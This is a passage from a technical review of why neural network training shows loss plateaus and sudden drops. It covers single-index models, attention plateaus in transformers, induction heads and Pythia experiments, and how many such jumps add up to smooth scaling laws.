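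Braun, Minh and Imaizumi (2025), in *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data*, allow any pattern of variances and analyse ordinary online SGD on one ReLU neuron, without the sphere and without any estimate of the variances. They measure m as the correlation between w·x and v·x. For k ≥ 3, the number of samples that suffices for m to reach a fixed positive value is about

n ≈ d_eff · m(0)^(−2(k−2))

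Here d_eff is the effective dimension, the sum of the variances in all directions divided by the largest variance. If all variances are equal, d_eff = d and m(0) ≈ 1/√d, so the formula gives d^(k−1) again. As before, one factor comes from the gradient noise and the other from the weak signal at the start. The squared length of the noise is now proportional to d_eff instead of d.

For example, suppose the variances fall off as 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on, and v is the direction with the largest variance. At d = 10,000, the effective dimension is about 200 and the starting correlation is about 1/√200 = 0.07. For k = 3, the formula gives 200² = 40,000 samples, compared with 100 million for isotropic inputs. In this example, d_eff grows as √d, so the threshold grows as d instead of d².

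The direction of v matters as much as the spread of the variances. Braun and colleagues assume that the variance along v is a fixed fraction of the largest variance. In the example above, the variance along a random direction would be only 2% of the largest, and this share shrinks as d grows, so the theorem would not apply. An ability that depends on an aspect of the input that rarely varies might gain nothing from a small d_eff.

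In a simulation with k = 2 and d = 1,000, Braun and colleagues raised the variance along v to seven times that of the other directions. This lowered d_eff from 1,000 to about 144, and learning was much faster. They present the theorem as evidence that ordinary SGD adapts to the data where SGD on the sphere does not. But their loss is 1 minus the product of label and prediction. It lacks the squared prediction that causes the trap on the sphere, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of the sphere.

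The lower bound covers only algorithms based on correlational queries, and it is smaller than the formula. There is a similar gap between d^(k/2) and d^(k−1) for isotropic inputs. The bound also excludes variances that fall very quickly, so nobody knows whether the formula is the best possible in general.

Unequal variances also change the shape of the drop. For example, *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence* found a slow descent for phase retrieval. If the variance of the i-th direction is proportional to i^(−a), with a > 1, the escape takes at most about log d units of time, and less for larger a. After the escape, the remaining error falls exponentially if the inputs are isotropic. With power-law inputs and a = 2, the upper bound on the time needed to halve the remaining gap in the correlation is about 16 times larger for each successive halving. The loss can be low while w is still far from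 v, because the learner has matched v only in the few high-variance directions. The shorter plateau and long tail make the learning curve look less like a sudden gain.

### Where the Gaussian theory holds up

Some departures from Gaussian inputs matter less. *On Single Index Models beyond Gaussian Data* (Bruna, Pillaud-Vivien and Zweig, 2023) covers inputs whose distribution looks the same from every direction but whose lengths can follow almost any distribution, such as inputs spread evenly over the surface of a sphere. Under mild conditions on the link function, the number of samples online SGD needs grows as the same power of d as with Gaussian inputs. The exponent comes from polynomials suited to the new distribution instead of the Hermite polynomials.

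Inputs on a sphere create one new difficulty, because the loss can have small bumps near m = 0 and SGD can get stuck if it starts among them. For one link function of degree 4 at d = 50, the bumps extend to m ≈ 0.31. The region they cover shrinks as 1/√d, the same rate as a typical starting correlation, so the probability that a random start falls outside it does not depend on d. From such a start, SGD learns in the usual time.

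*Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* (Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to all spherically symmetric inputs and recovers the Gaussian results as a special case. The thresholds therefore do not require Gaussian inputs.

The guarantees are much narrower when the symmetry is only approximate. Bruna and colleagues show that SGD succeeds on inputs that are very close to Gaussian in every two-dimensional projection, but only for k ≤ 2 and with an extra overhead that is polynomial in d. They could not tell whether this overhead is necessary or an artifact of their proof. For inputs with independent, non-Gaussian coordinates, they argue that the loss is still close to the loss for Gaussian inputs as long as both w and v are spread over many coordinates. They conjecture that SGD rarely visits points where w is concentrated on a few coordinates, but have not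 proved it.

These results are compatible with those on shifts and variances, because spherical symmetry makes the average input zero and all variances equal, which rules out both changes that remove the plateau. Text lacks this symmetry, so the d^(k−1) threshold seems to be a worst case for language models. It requires that the input distribution contain no information about the hidden direction.

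### How depth shrinks the search

Extra layers cannot compensate for a first layer whose weights are nearly perpendicular to the hidden directions, because they receive almost no information about those directions. Barzilai and Shamir's lower bound for deep networks, including transformers, depends only on the first layer's weights, so it holds whatever method trains the other layers, as long as the gradients stay well behaved. The theorem assumes that the inputs have mean zero, so it does not conflict with the results on shifted inputs.

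Depth can help with what comes next. Two-layer networks that reuse data already learn many multi-index targets efficiently. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, therefore studied hierarchical targets in which the number of hidden directions grows with d. The label comes from three operations:

1. Project the input onto d^ε hidden directions, where ε lies between 0 and 1. For d = 10,000 and ε = 1/2, this leaves 100 numbers.
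2. Apply a polynomial of degree r to each of these numbers and add up the results with certain weights. This leaves a single number h.
3. Apply a function g to h.

The thresholds come from counting unknowns. There are d^ε hidden directions with d coordinates each, so the first layer needs about d^(1+ε) samples. A polynomial of degree r in d^ε variables has on the order of d^(rε) coefficients, so the second layer needs about that many samples to compute h. The last layer only has to learn a function of one variable, which takes very few samples. Each layer reduces the dimension that the next one must search, from d to d^ε and then to 1.

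In their main example, ε = 1/2, r = 3 and g is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function. The polynomial is (z² − 1) + (z³ − 3z). Both thresholds are then d^1.5, or one million samples at d = 10,000. The table compares three kinds of learner, leaving out constants:

| Learner | d^1.5 (1 million) | d² (100 million) | d³ (1 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | Nothing | Quadratic part | Cubic part |
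| Two-layer network | Quadratic and cubic parts | No further part | Part of degree 6 |
| Three-layer network | Whole target | Whole target | Whole target |

A kernel method has to fit polynomials in all 10,000 input coordinates. A two-layer network finds the 100 relevant numbers and fits polynomials in those, which is much easier. But it has no layer to compute h, so it must approximate the hyperbolic tangent of a polynomial with polynomials of increasing degree. The three-layer network avoids this by computing h first.

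If r were 4, the second threshold would be d², and a plot of final error against the number of samples would have two separate drops. Deeper targets can have more drops, but there can be fewer drops than stages. Suppose the dimension shrinks from d to d^(1/2), then to d^(1/4), then to 1, with cubic polynomials at both of the later stages. By Dandi and colleagues' argument, the first two thresholds are d^1.5 and d^1.75. The last stage needs only d^0.75 samples, so the network completes it as soon as the second stage is done, and the three stages produce two drops.

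The proof covers a much narrower case, three-layer networks trained one layer at a time. The first layer takes a few steps on fresh, large batches, with each neuron's weight vector kept at a fixed length. The second layer then restarts and takes one large step, which the algorithm rescales using the correlations among the first layer's outputs. Without this rescaling, the second threshold would be d^(2rε), or d³ in the example. A standard regression then fits the last layer.

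The assumptions also exclude the kind of target that requires a long search, because the function g must have k = 1 and the polynomial must have k = 2. Dandi and colleagues think a condition like this is unavoidable for gradient descent without data reuse, and their example of a target that violates it is the sign of a product of three different h's. With reuse, they expect the generative exponent to replace k. Depth lowers the dimension of the network's search, but a parity of high-level features can still produce a plateau at the level where those features appear.

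So far, only experiments address whether the same thing happens when all layers train together. Dandi and colleagues trained three-layer networks on almost the same target, using standard backpropagation and small batches. The error was similar to that of layer-by-layer training, and lower than the best a two-layer network could reach with a comparable amount of data. They also measured how strongly the first layer overlapped with the hidden directions and how strongly the second layer's signals correlated with h. Both rose gradually near n = d^1.5, as one would expect at low d. These results support the mechanism for one target with three layers, but they provide little evidence about networks with dozens of layers, whose features nobody designed in advance.

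### Assigning d and k to a real ability

In all these theorems, the researcher chooses the hidden direction and therefore knows d and k. These quantities are not known in advance for an ability such as translating a sentence or adding numbers written in words. A brief literature search found no study that measures either one for a natural-language ability.

*Fast Escape, Slow Convergence* comes closest to addressing realistic data. It remarks that the variances of text embeddings, the lists of numbers models use to represent text, fall off slowly, and uses this to motivate the power-law model. It does not estimate d_eff for any language task, and its hidden direction is random.

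Effective dimension should be the easiest of the quantities to measure. One could record the signals entering a layer on a large sample of text, add up their variances and divide the sum by the largest variance. But the result would depend on the layer and would change during training as earlier layers learn. In Dandi and colleagues' hierarchical targets, the relevant dimension is d for the first layer and d^ε for the second, and the second layer's dimension reaches that value only after the first layer has finished learning.

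The information exponent is of little use for natural data because it depends on whether a term is exactly zero, and in natural data hardly anything is. A slight shift or bias in the inputs formally lowers the exponent to 1, yet the wait can still be as long as before, as the six-bit parity shows. The size of the linear signal relative to the noise would be more informative.

Without independent measurements, a power law can fit too many outcomes. Suppose that doubling a network's width makes a plateau four times as long. If d is the width, the plateau's length grows as d² and k = 3. If d is instead an effective dimension that grows as the square root of the width and also sets the starting correlation, the same observation implies k = 5. If d is the vocabulary size, which did not change, the theory predicts no difference, so the longer plateau must have another cause.

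Saved checkpoints from a training run may offer a way around this. A researcher could take a direction that the model uses after a jump, treat it as v, and compute m at each earlier checkpoint. During a search with a constant step size, the growth of m per sample should be proportional to m^(k−1), so a log-log plot of growth against m would have slope k − 1. This would estimate an effective k without knowledge of the link function. The checkpoints would have to be close enough together to follow m through the plateau, and the direction would have to keep the same meaning while the layers below it change. Choosing v with hindsight could also make m seem above chance from the beginning only because the final weights retain part of their random initial values.

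## Do transformers plateau for the same reason?

Most of the proofs so far concern networks that receive a single input vector. A transformer receives a sequence of tokens and also has to learn which earlier tokens matter for the next prediction. It learns this through its attention heads. At each position, a head scores every token so far, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens' representations. The weights are computed with softmax, which makes each weight proportional to the exponential of its score.

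In an untrained transformer the attention scores are nearly equal, so each of T tokens has a weight of about 1/T. If the answer depends on one token out of 1,000, that token initially contributes about a thousandth of the average. Its signal is therefore weak even if the network doesn't have to find a hidden direction in many dimensions.

### Induction heads

The best-known jump within a language model's training run is the appearance of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. A head in an early layer adds information about the previous token to each token's representation. The induction head, in a later layer, uses this information to find the token that followed the earlier "Mrs", and raises the probability of "Dursley".

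Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training. They measured a model's gain from context as its loss at the 50th token of a text minus its loss at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this gain rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed constant. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss had a small bump. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became much better at completing names that had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs" in the text.

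The gain from context was about the same in models of very different sizes. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that induction heads form very early in training at every size, as long as the model has several attention heads and at least two layers. Among such models, this sudden gain during training therefore doesn't produce a sudden gain as model size increases.

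Removing the induction heads from a finished model can't establish that they caused the new ability because, as Barez and colleagues point out, it shows only that the finished model needs them. Olsson and colleagues provide better evidence: they changed the architecture, and this changed when the jump happened. Each head normally finds tokens by their "keys". The change let a head mix each token's key with the key of the token before it, so an induction head no longer needed help from an earlier layer. The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 snapshots of each, and they note that learning to combine layers might have produced both the heads and other ways of using context.

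An unusual batch of training data does not seem to be the trigger. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples contributed most to the heads and found them spread evenly over training, even though the heads' measured strength jumped. The heads continued to develop when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in the critical window, and influential examples from earlier or later in training also worked when used in that window. We would expect this if many ordinary examples gradually build up the circuit.

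### Grammar in a masked language model

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Schwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found another jump in BERT, a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. Some of BERT's heads learn to attend from a word to its grammatical neighbours, such as from a noun to the adjective that modifies it. They tested at many checkpoints how well the attention weights identified each word's grammatical parent, and also tested whether the model preferred grammatical sentences to slightly altered, ungrammatical ones.

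The loss fell steeply in two stages between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Grammatical attention rose sharply during the first, and the preference for grammatical sentences rose in the second. Both changes were also abrupt on continuous measures, so pass-or-fail scoring did not create them. The timing was consistent across three random seeds.

Chen and colleagues then added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps:

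| Training | Loss | Accuracy on grammatical pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% |
| Grammatical attention penalised | 2.02 | 67% |
| Grammatical attention rewarded | 2.39 | 74% |

The penalty prevented the grammar jump, which is good evidence that the ability depends on this kind of attention. The reward brought early improvements but left the loss higher, so the pattern that ends one plateau is not necessarily good for the rest of training. Penalising the pattern also revealed a different, earlier drop in the loss, at around 6,000 steps. Chen and colleagues attribute it to a competing strategy that uses context more diffusely. A single-direction search has no such competition, because its loss depends on only one quantity.

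### A plateau without a hidden direction

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) built a model simple enough that they could calculate how long uniform attention delays learning. Each input is a sequence of T random tokens, and each token is a vector of d independent normal numbers with variance 1/d. The correct output is a fixed matrix W* times the last token. The model computes a weighted average of all the tokens and multiplies it by its own matrix W, so it has to learn both to put its weight on the last token and to make W match W*.

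Two numbers describe the learner's progress. Let r be the component of W along W*, and let a be the lead of the last token's attention score over the others. Both start at 0. While the attention is nearly uniform, the average contains only 1/T of the relevant token, so the gradient that moves W towards W* is proportional to 1/T. The attention score has no gradient at all at first, because with W = 0 the output is zero wherever the learner attends. Near the start, and without noise, the equations are

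dr/dt = c · (1 + a)

da/dt = c · r

with c = 1/(T√d). The output weights have to align first. Once they have begun to do so, attending to the right token lowers the loss, so a grows. More attention then strengthens the signal for the output weights, which in turn strengthens the signal for attention. The solution is

r = sinh(ct), a = cosh(ct) − 1

At first, r grows like ct and a only like (ct)²/2. Later both grow exponentially. Putting the solution into the loss gives the time at which it has fallen by a fraction ε:

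t ≈ ½ · T√d · ln(2ε · T√d)

The plateau is therefore of order T√d, up to a logarithm. Even the logarithm mostly disappears if one takes into account that softmax makes attention grow exponentially with a. The equations then become dr/dt = c · e^a and da/dt = c · r · e^a, so a = r²/2, and the time until attention shoots up is

T√d · ∫ e^(−r²/2) dr = √(π/2) · T√d ≈ 1.25 · T√d

where the integral runs from 0 to infinity. For T = 512 and d = 64 this gives about 5,100 units of time. In simulations of the model, Zucchet and colleagues fitted the plateau's length by a power law, T^0.99 · d^0.49 times a constant, which gives about 5,600.

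In this approximation, attention to the relevant token rises only from 0.20% to 0.25% in the first half of the plateau. After nine tenths of the plateau, it is still below 1%, and the loss has fallen by about 0.3%. The curve looks similar to the one for the k = 3 search, although nothing here resembles a third-order term. The loss has a linear term in r from the start, so its slope is never exactly zero, but that term's coefficient is only 1/(T√d).

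### From the toy model to small transformers

Zucchet and colleagues next trained ordinary small transformers on a harder version of the task. The relevant token now appeared at a random position, and an extra input marked it. The loss still had a plateau and a sharp drop, but the exponents changed. The last two columns of the table show how much longer the plateau becomes when T or d doubles:

| Learner | Fitted length | T doubled | d doubled |
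|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, no noise | T^0.99 · d^0.49 | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |
| Two-layer transformer, Adam | T^0.80 · d^1.29 | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| One-layer transformer, Adam | T^0.57 · d^1.31 | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
| One-layer transformer, SGD | T^1.07 · d^1.44 | 2.1 times | 2.7 times |

The toy model correctly predicts that longer contexts and larger inputs delay the drop, but its exponent for d is unreliable. The √d depends on the convention that each coordinate has variance 1/d. If the variance were 1, the gradients would be d times as large and the same calculation would give T/√d. The model's plateau lengths are also in units of noise-free time rather than training steps.

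On the hardest versions of the task, Adam was almost 100 times faster than SGD, and it roughly halved the exponent of T. The exponent also depended on how the transformer could find the relevant token. Under Adam, it fell to about 0.3 when the token's position was fixed. A power law fitted to one such experiment may therefore be a poor guide to another.

Repetition shortens the plateau. If the relevant token appears B times in the context, it starts with B times as much attention, and the plateau shrinks to about T√d/B. In the transformer trained with Adam, the exponent of B was −0.80, the same magnitude as the exponent of T.

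The other kind of repetition occurs across examples. Suppose that, with probability p, the relevant token is one particular vector. The output weights then learn what to do with this vector quickly, which draws attention to the right position, which helps the weights learn the rest. The predicted length becomes

T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

For d = 256, this is 1.8 times shorter at p = 0.1 and 8 times shorter at p = 0.5. The speed-up also appears on test data without repetition. A common token gives the learner an easy direction to start from, as unequal variances do for a single-index learner. The drawbacks are slower progress later and, in transformers with heavy repetition, overfitting.

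Zucchet and colleagues also tested a task that requires an induction head. The transformer sees a list of token pairs, then the first member of one pair, and has to produce the second. The time to reach 5% accuracy grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25 and the vocabulary size to the power 0.79, so doubling the number of pairs made it almost five times as long. They explain the high exponent by saying that two attention layers have to become selective together, each depending on the other, and both layers did change at the same time. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived a similar result for a simplified transformer, in which the time until an induction head appears is quadratic in the context length. They also found that only three directions in parameter space account for its appearance.

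### Repeated outputs and hidden progress

A transformer can also show characteristic symptoms on the plateau. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to add neighbouring numbers. Given 16 numbers, the model had to copy the first, then output the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. Every batch was fresh, so the plateau was not a case of grokking.

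The transformer soon learned to copy the first number but failed on the sums. Within about 50 steps, about 80% of neighbouring outputs were identical, although the untrained network had rarely repeated itself. The representations at different output positions also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Between steps 50 and 150 the loss barely fell, but a growing share of attention went to the right positions, and both the repetition and the similarity between representations began to decrease. As in parity learning, the network was making progress before the loss fell noticeably.

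To test whether attention was holding the network back, Gopalani and Hu changed it during training:

- Multiplying attention at the right positions by 10 from the start made the network learn faster, and similarity peaked at about 0.6.
- Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened the plateau and the period of repeated outputs.
- Fixing the embeddings and attention weights at their final values removed the plateau, even though the later layers started from random weights.
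- Fixing the feed-forward layer or the embeddings at their final values, with the rest untrained, left a substantial plateau.

The last result fits poorly with a simple reading of the toy model, in which supplying the right output weights at the start would cut the wait from about 1.25 · T√d to about T, a tenfold reduction at d = 64. The comparison is inexact, because the toy model's output matrix also represents the attention layer's output weights, which Gopalani and Hu did not supply separately. But in their task, learning where to attend seems to be the main obstacle, far more than learning what to do with the result.

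Plateaus also occurred with SGD, with softmax attention and with more layers. Some tasks had hardly any plateau. Copying or reversing a sequence took much less time to learn than adding neighbours, and a task whose correct output repeats one token had no plateau in the loss. Networks with small internal representations, of width 64 or 128, took longer to learn, whereas we would expect them to learn faster if width played the role of d in the search theory.

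Gopalani and Hu found the same symptoms in real language models. They put 100 science questions to early checkpoints of four Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and generated eight tokens for each question. The similarity of the representations rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 at initialisation to above 0.9 within a few training steps. Many answers consisted of one repeated token, such as a line break. In another model, OLMo-2 7B, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600.

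These traces are weak evidence about the cause of later jumps. A model that has learned only which tokens are common will make nearly the same prediction everywhere, so it could produce repeated outputs and similar representations without any search for an attention pattern. Gopalani and Hu did not intervene on attention in the large models.

### Sudden abilities in Pythia

Later work by Baherwani and colleagues includes such an intervention. They studied Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, each trained from ten random starts. The tasks were copying a sequence of numbers, completing a word that had appeared before, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence received something. For each run, they found the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the most likely.

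They then inserted attention patterns from that checkpoint into the one before it. To choose the 16 heads, they first inserted each head's pattern on its own and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token. They excluded from the ranking any heads whose attention had merely shifted towards the first token of the prompt, a common pattern that is hard to interpret.

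The insertion recovered most of the gain in all four tasks, so the older model must already have been able to use the right token once attention had selected it. This fits Zucchet and colleagues' model, where useful output weights come before selective attention. But the researchers chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt that they used to measure the combined effect, so the result looks somewhat stronger than it would on new prompts.

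Each task also consisted of a single prompt because, as Baherwani and colleagues explain, different prompts for the same task become solvable at different times, so averaging over them would blur the jumps. They suggest that a model may suddenly learn how to copy but learn more gradually when to do so. To check whether the prompts rely on the same circuit, they compared the top 16 heads across several copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter models. On average, two prompts shared 23% of all the heads in either set, against about 5% for randomly chosen heads. In the seed with the least overlap, the figure was 7%. The circuits are partly shared, but a jump on one prompt does not amount to a jump in a general ability.

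The measure of performance is less of a problem here than in many studies of emergence, because a pass-or-fail threshold can't have caused the jump. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a companion essay, stresses that the jump appears in a continuous quantity, the probability of the correct token, which rose from near zero to about 0.6 in one 410-million-parameter model. However, early progress can still be invisible on a plot of probability, where a rise from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 looks flat.

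It is harder to judge how abrupt the jumps are, because after the first few hundred steps Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about two billion tokens. The induction window in Olsson and colleagues' models lasted about 2.5 billion tokens. A change that seems instantaneous in Pythia may therefore have taken many hundreds of steps. That is still sudden relative to a run of 143,000 steps, but the checkpoints are too sparse to show how the relevant attention grew.

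Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that all their models have fewer than a billion parameters and that the tasks are elementary. Their results establish a plausible cause for a few simple jumps within a training run. It remains unknown whether attention is also the obstacle when a model learns to write a program or plan an experiment.

### Supplying the right pattern

Natural text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also built tasks that have one. In the linear-map task, the input is 16 random bits and the output is another 16. Each output bit is the parity of a different set of three input bits, and these sets stay fixed throughout training. A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned this task in steps, usually one output bit at a time. During one of these drops in loss, two heads changed from nearly uniform attention to attending to the correct three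 positions.

Adding a bonus to the correct attention scores removed the plateaus, and the network learned the task almost immediately. The effect was largest when each output depended on eight bits. In that case, the network learned the task in under 1,000 steps, whereas it made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bonus.

Here the attention plateau is nearly the same as the single-index search. Each output is a sparse parity with a leap of 3, and no transformation of its yes-or-no label makes it easier to learn. The positions of the relevant bits correspond to the hidden direction. But the researchers chose this target, so the result does not show that language contains many like it.

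The companion essay proposes that the model searches over possible patterns, because the task was hardest when each output depended on about half the input bits. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 positions out of 16, but only 560 ways to choose 3. The difficulty may also depend on how far the right pattern is from the starting pattern, which would explain the easy end of the range equally well. If an output depends on all 16 bits, uniform attention is already correct, since the average gives the number of ones and the next layer can compute the parity from that.

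More heads lowered the final loss, and the essay compares heads to lottery tickets, each with its own chance of finding the pattern. But there is little evidence that the heads search independently. A lower loss after a fixed number of steps could equally come from faster growth in heads that work together. Zucchet and colleagues found slightly longer plateaus with more heads, though they didn't adjust the learning rate for each network. In Barak and colleagues' parity experiments, once networks reached a moderate width, adding neurons also stopped shortening the typical wait.

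A second task isolates the effect of context length. Its sequences come from cellular automata, in which each cell's next value depends on three neighbouring cells, under one of 256 possible rules. The attention pattern is simple and always the same, but the plateau lengthened steadily as the number of cells grew, and with 512 cells the transformer learned nothing in 10,000 steps. With a bonus for the correct positions, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every length. The number of rules did not affect the plateau's length. A small part of the growth may be due to batch size, because each batch held fewer sequences when they were longer.

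### Comparison with the single-index search

The two theories share a feedback loop that starts from a weak signal, but the source of the weakness is different:

| | Single-index search, k ≥ 3 | Sparse-attention model |
|---|---|---|
| Why the signal is weak | The learned direction starts almost perpendicular to the true one, with m ≈ 1/√d | The relevant token starts with only 1/T of the attention |
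| What strengthens it | m itself, which grows in proportion to m^(k−1) | Output weights and attention, each of which speeds up the other |
| Length of the plateau | About d^(k−1) samples | About T√d units of noise-free time |
| Effect of the random start | Can change the length more than tenfold | Small when d is large |
| What removes the plateau | A start at m = 0.5 | The right attention pattern |

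Transformers can also have a plateau of the first kind. In *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks*, Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified attention layer whose scores depend on one trainable direction. The target depends on the projections of all tokens onto an unknown direction. Its sequence information exponent is the lowest total degree at which a product of Hermite polynomials, one per token, correlates with it. For example, a target equal to the product of two tokens' projections has exponent 2. When the exponent is 3 or more, online SGD needs about d^(exponent − 1) samples, as it does when the input is a single vector.

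In that model, extra tokens can help because they all carry information about the same direction. If the target sums z² − 1 over the tokens, a network that shares weights across tokens needs only about 1/L² as many steps as one with separate weights for each token. In Zucchet and colleagues' task, all tokens but one are noise, so a longer sequence slows learning. A longer context can therefore lengthen or shorten a plateau, depending on how many tokens are informative.

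Comparing runs with different random seeds can help distinguish the two mechanisms. In the sparse-attention model, training pushes the output weights steadily from the first step, and random initial weights should change the plateau's length by only about 5% at d = 256. Five simulated runs with different seeds stayed close to the theoretical curve. The wide scatter among Pythia runs looks more like a search, while the consistent timing in BERT looks more like the steady push. Neither comparison is conclusive. Attention scores in a real transformer come from the product of two weight matrices that both start small and random, which could make the plateau's length depend on the seed even if the relevant token is easy to recognise.

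Adam also affects the two kinds of plateau differently. It rescales gradients, so a small but consistent signal can still produce steps of normal size, which probably explains much of Adam's advantage on the sparse-attention task. The single-index search is long because the signal is buried in noise, and Adam cannot compensate for this in the same way because it scales signal and noise by the same factor. A larger batch does reduce the noise. If noise causes a language model's plateau, larger batches should cut the number of steps before the jump but leave the number of tokens about the same. If small but consistent gradients cause it, larger batches should hardly change the number of steps, so the model would use more tokens.

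## How can many sudden transitions give a smooth loss curve?

The theory predicts that the loss will plateau and then drop suddenly, whether the network is learning a hidden direction or an attention pattern. But the pretraining loss of a large language model follows a smooth power law with few visible drops. Both can be true if the loss is a sum over a great many skills that the model learns at different times. Each skill then produces its own sudden drop, but nearly all of these drops are too small to notice in the total.

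### Adding up single-index targets

Ren and colleagues proved that this works for one class of targets. Each target is a weighted sum of P single-index parts:

f(x) = a₁ · σ(v₁·x) + a₂ · σ(v₂·x) + … + a_P · σ(v_P·x), with a_p proportional to p^(−β)

All parts share the link function σ, but each has its own hidden direction v_p. The exponent β is greater than 1/2. A two-layer network learns all the parts together, using online SGD on the squared error.

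Take a single part with k = 4, and let m be the correlation between its direction and the neuron that will find it. Leaving out noise, as long as m is small,

d(m²)/dt = 8 · a_p · m⁴, so m(t)² = 1 / (1/m(0)² − 8 · a_p · t)

The plateau therefore ends around t = 1/(8 · a_p · m(0)²). This time is inversely proportional to the weight a_p, so the network learns part p at a time proportional to p^β. The squared error then drops by an amount proportional to a_p², and therefore to p^(−2β).

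Once the network has learned the first p parts, the remaining loss is the sum of all the drops still to come:

Σ q^(−2β) over q > p ≈ p^(1−2β) / (2β − 1)

Since p grows in proportion to t^(1/β), the loss falls as

L(t) ∝ t^((1−2β)/β)

For β = 1 the exponent is −1. Ten times the training learns ten times as many parts and leaves about a tenth of the loss:

| Training time | Parts learned | Loss left | Share of the remaining loss removed by the latest part |
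|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 39% | 61% |
| 10 | 10 | 5.8% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.60% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.1% |

The first few sudden drops in the loss are easy to see. By the hundredth part, each drop removes only 1% of the remaining loss, and on a logarithmic time axis the drops are so close together that they look like a straight line.

The power laws of language models are much flatter than this, and matching them requires a β only just above 1/2. With β = 0.513, the exponent is about −0.05. With ten times the training, the model then learns almost 90 times as many parts, but its loss falls by only 11%.

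### Why the parts do not get in each other's way

The derivation treats each part as if it were learned separately. In a shared network, too many neurons could converge on the strongest part, or neurons could interfere with one another, and most of the proof is devoted to ruling this out. The proof requires strong assumptions: the hidden directions must be perpendicular, the inputs must be isotropic Gaussian, and the link function must be even, with k above 2. The number of parts can grow only as a small power of d. The network needs somewhat more neurons than the parts it will learn, and its initial weights must be tiny.

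The neurons train independently at first because their weights are tiny and their outputs are too small to affect the error. In this network a neuron's output weight equals the squared length of its input weights, and that length grows only once the neuron points almost exactly along a hidden direction. Its output then cancels the corresponding part of the target, which removes that part from the gradient, so any other neurons drifting towards the same direction stop. Ren and colleagues compare this to deflation, a method of decomposing tensors that subtracts each component after finding it. Earlier analyses used minus the product of label and output as the loss for the first layer, which gives no such cancellation. Their bounds on the amount of training needed grew faster than any polynomial when some parts of the target were much weaker than others.

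The theorem also shows that, as d grows, the time a part takes to go from almost unlearned to almost perfect shrinks relative to the wait before that transition. The order in which parts are learned depends on both their weights and where the neurons start. For k = 4 it depends on a_p · m(0)², so a weaker part can be learned before a slightly stronger one if some neuron happens to start closer to it.

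In a simulation with 1,024 parts, d = 2,048 and β = 0.8, the loss curves had stairs early on, then followed a power law, then flattened at a level that depended on the network's width. The best loss for a given amount of compute fell at roughly the predicted rate. The simulation used noise-free gradient descent, so it tests how the parts add up but not how SGD noise affects them.

With real samples, the exponent also depends on the learning rate. The law above holds for a fixed rate, which must be small enough for the network to learn the weakest part it needs to learn. With the best rate for each data budget, the number of samples needed for part p instead grows as p^(2β), and the loss falls as n^((1−2β)/(2β)). For β = 1, ten times the data then reduces the loss to 32% of its previous value, compared with 10% at the fixed rate. The curve is flatter, but the loss is lower than at the fixed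 rate for every budget below the full one.

Similar sums occur in settings the proof doesn't cover. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025) reports a power law for online SGD on parts with k = 2, whose plateaus last only about log d. In *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery*, Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues (2026) studied a hierarchical target with several layers. They proved that each hidden feature becomes detectable once the number of samples reaches a sharp threshold, inversely proportional to the square of the feature's weight, and that these transitions add up to a power law. This extends the additive explanation to deeper targets, but it doesn't show that SGD would behave the same way, because their algorithm extracts the features from the leading eigenvectors of a matrix.

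### Quanta and multitask parity

The additive idea is older than Ren and colleagues' proof. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that prediction relies on discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most useful ones first. The frequency with which a quantum is needed to predict text is proportional to r^(−(α+1)), where r is its rank in this order. Once the model has learned the first R quanta, its loss above the floor is proportional to R^(−α). If the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, the loss above the floor falls with training time t as t^(−α/(α+1)).

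The algebra is nearly the same as for the single-index parts, with frequencies in place of weights. A quantum that takes ten times as long to learn removes a tenth as much loss, whereas a single-index part that takes ten times as long removes a hundredth as much, because the loss it removes depends on the square of its weight. The larger difference is that Michaud and colleagues assumed the learning times, while Ren and colleagues derived them from gradient descent.

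Michaud and colleagues combined 500 sparse parities in one dataset to show that a network can behave this way. Each input had 100 random bits, plus control bits that specified which parity to compute. The frequencies of the parities followed a power law. The loss on each parity stayed on a plateau and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly.

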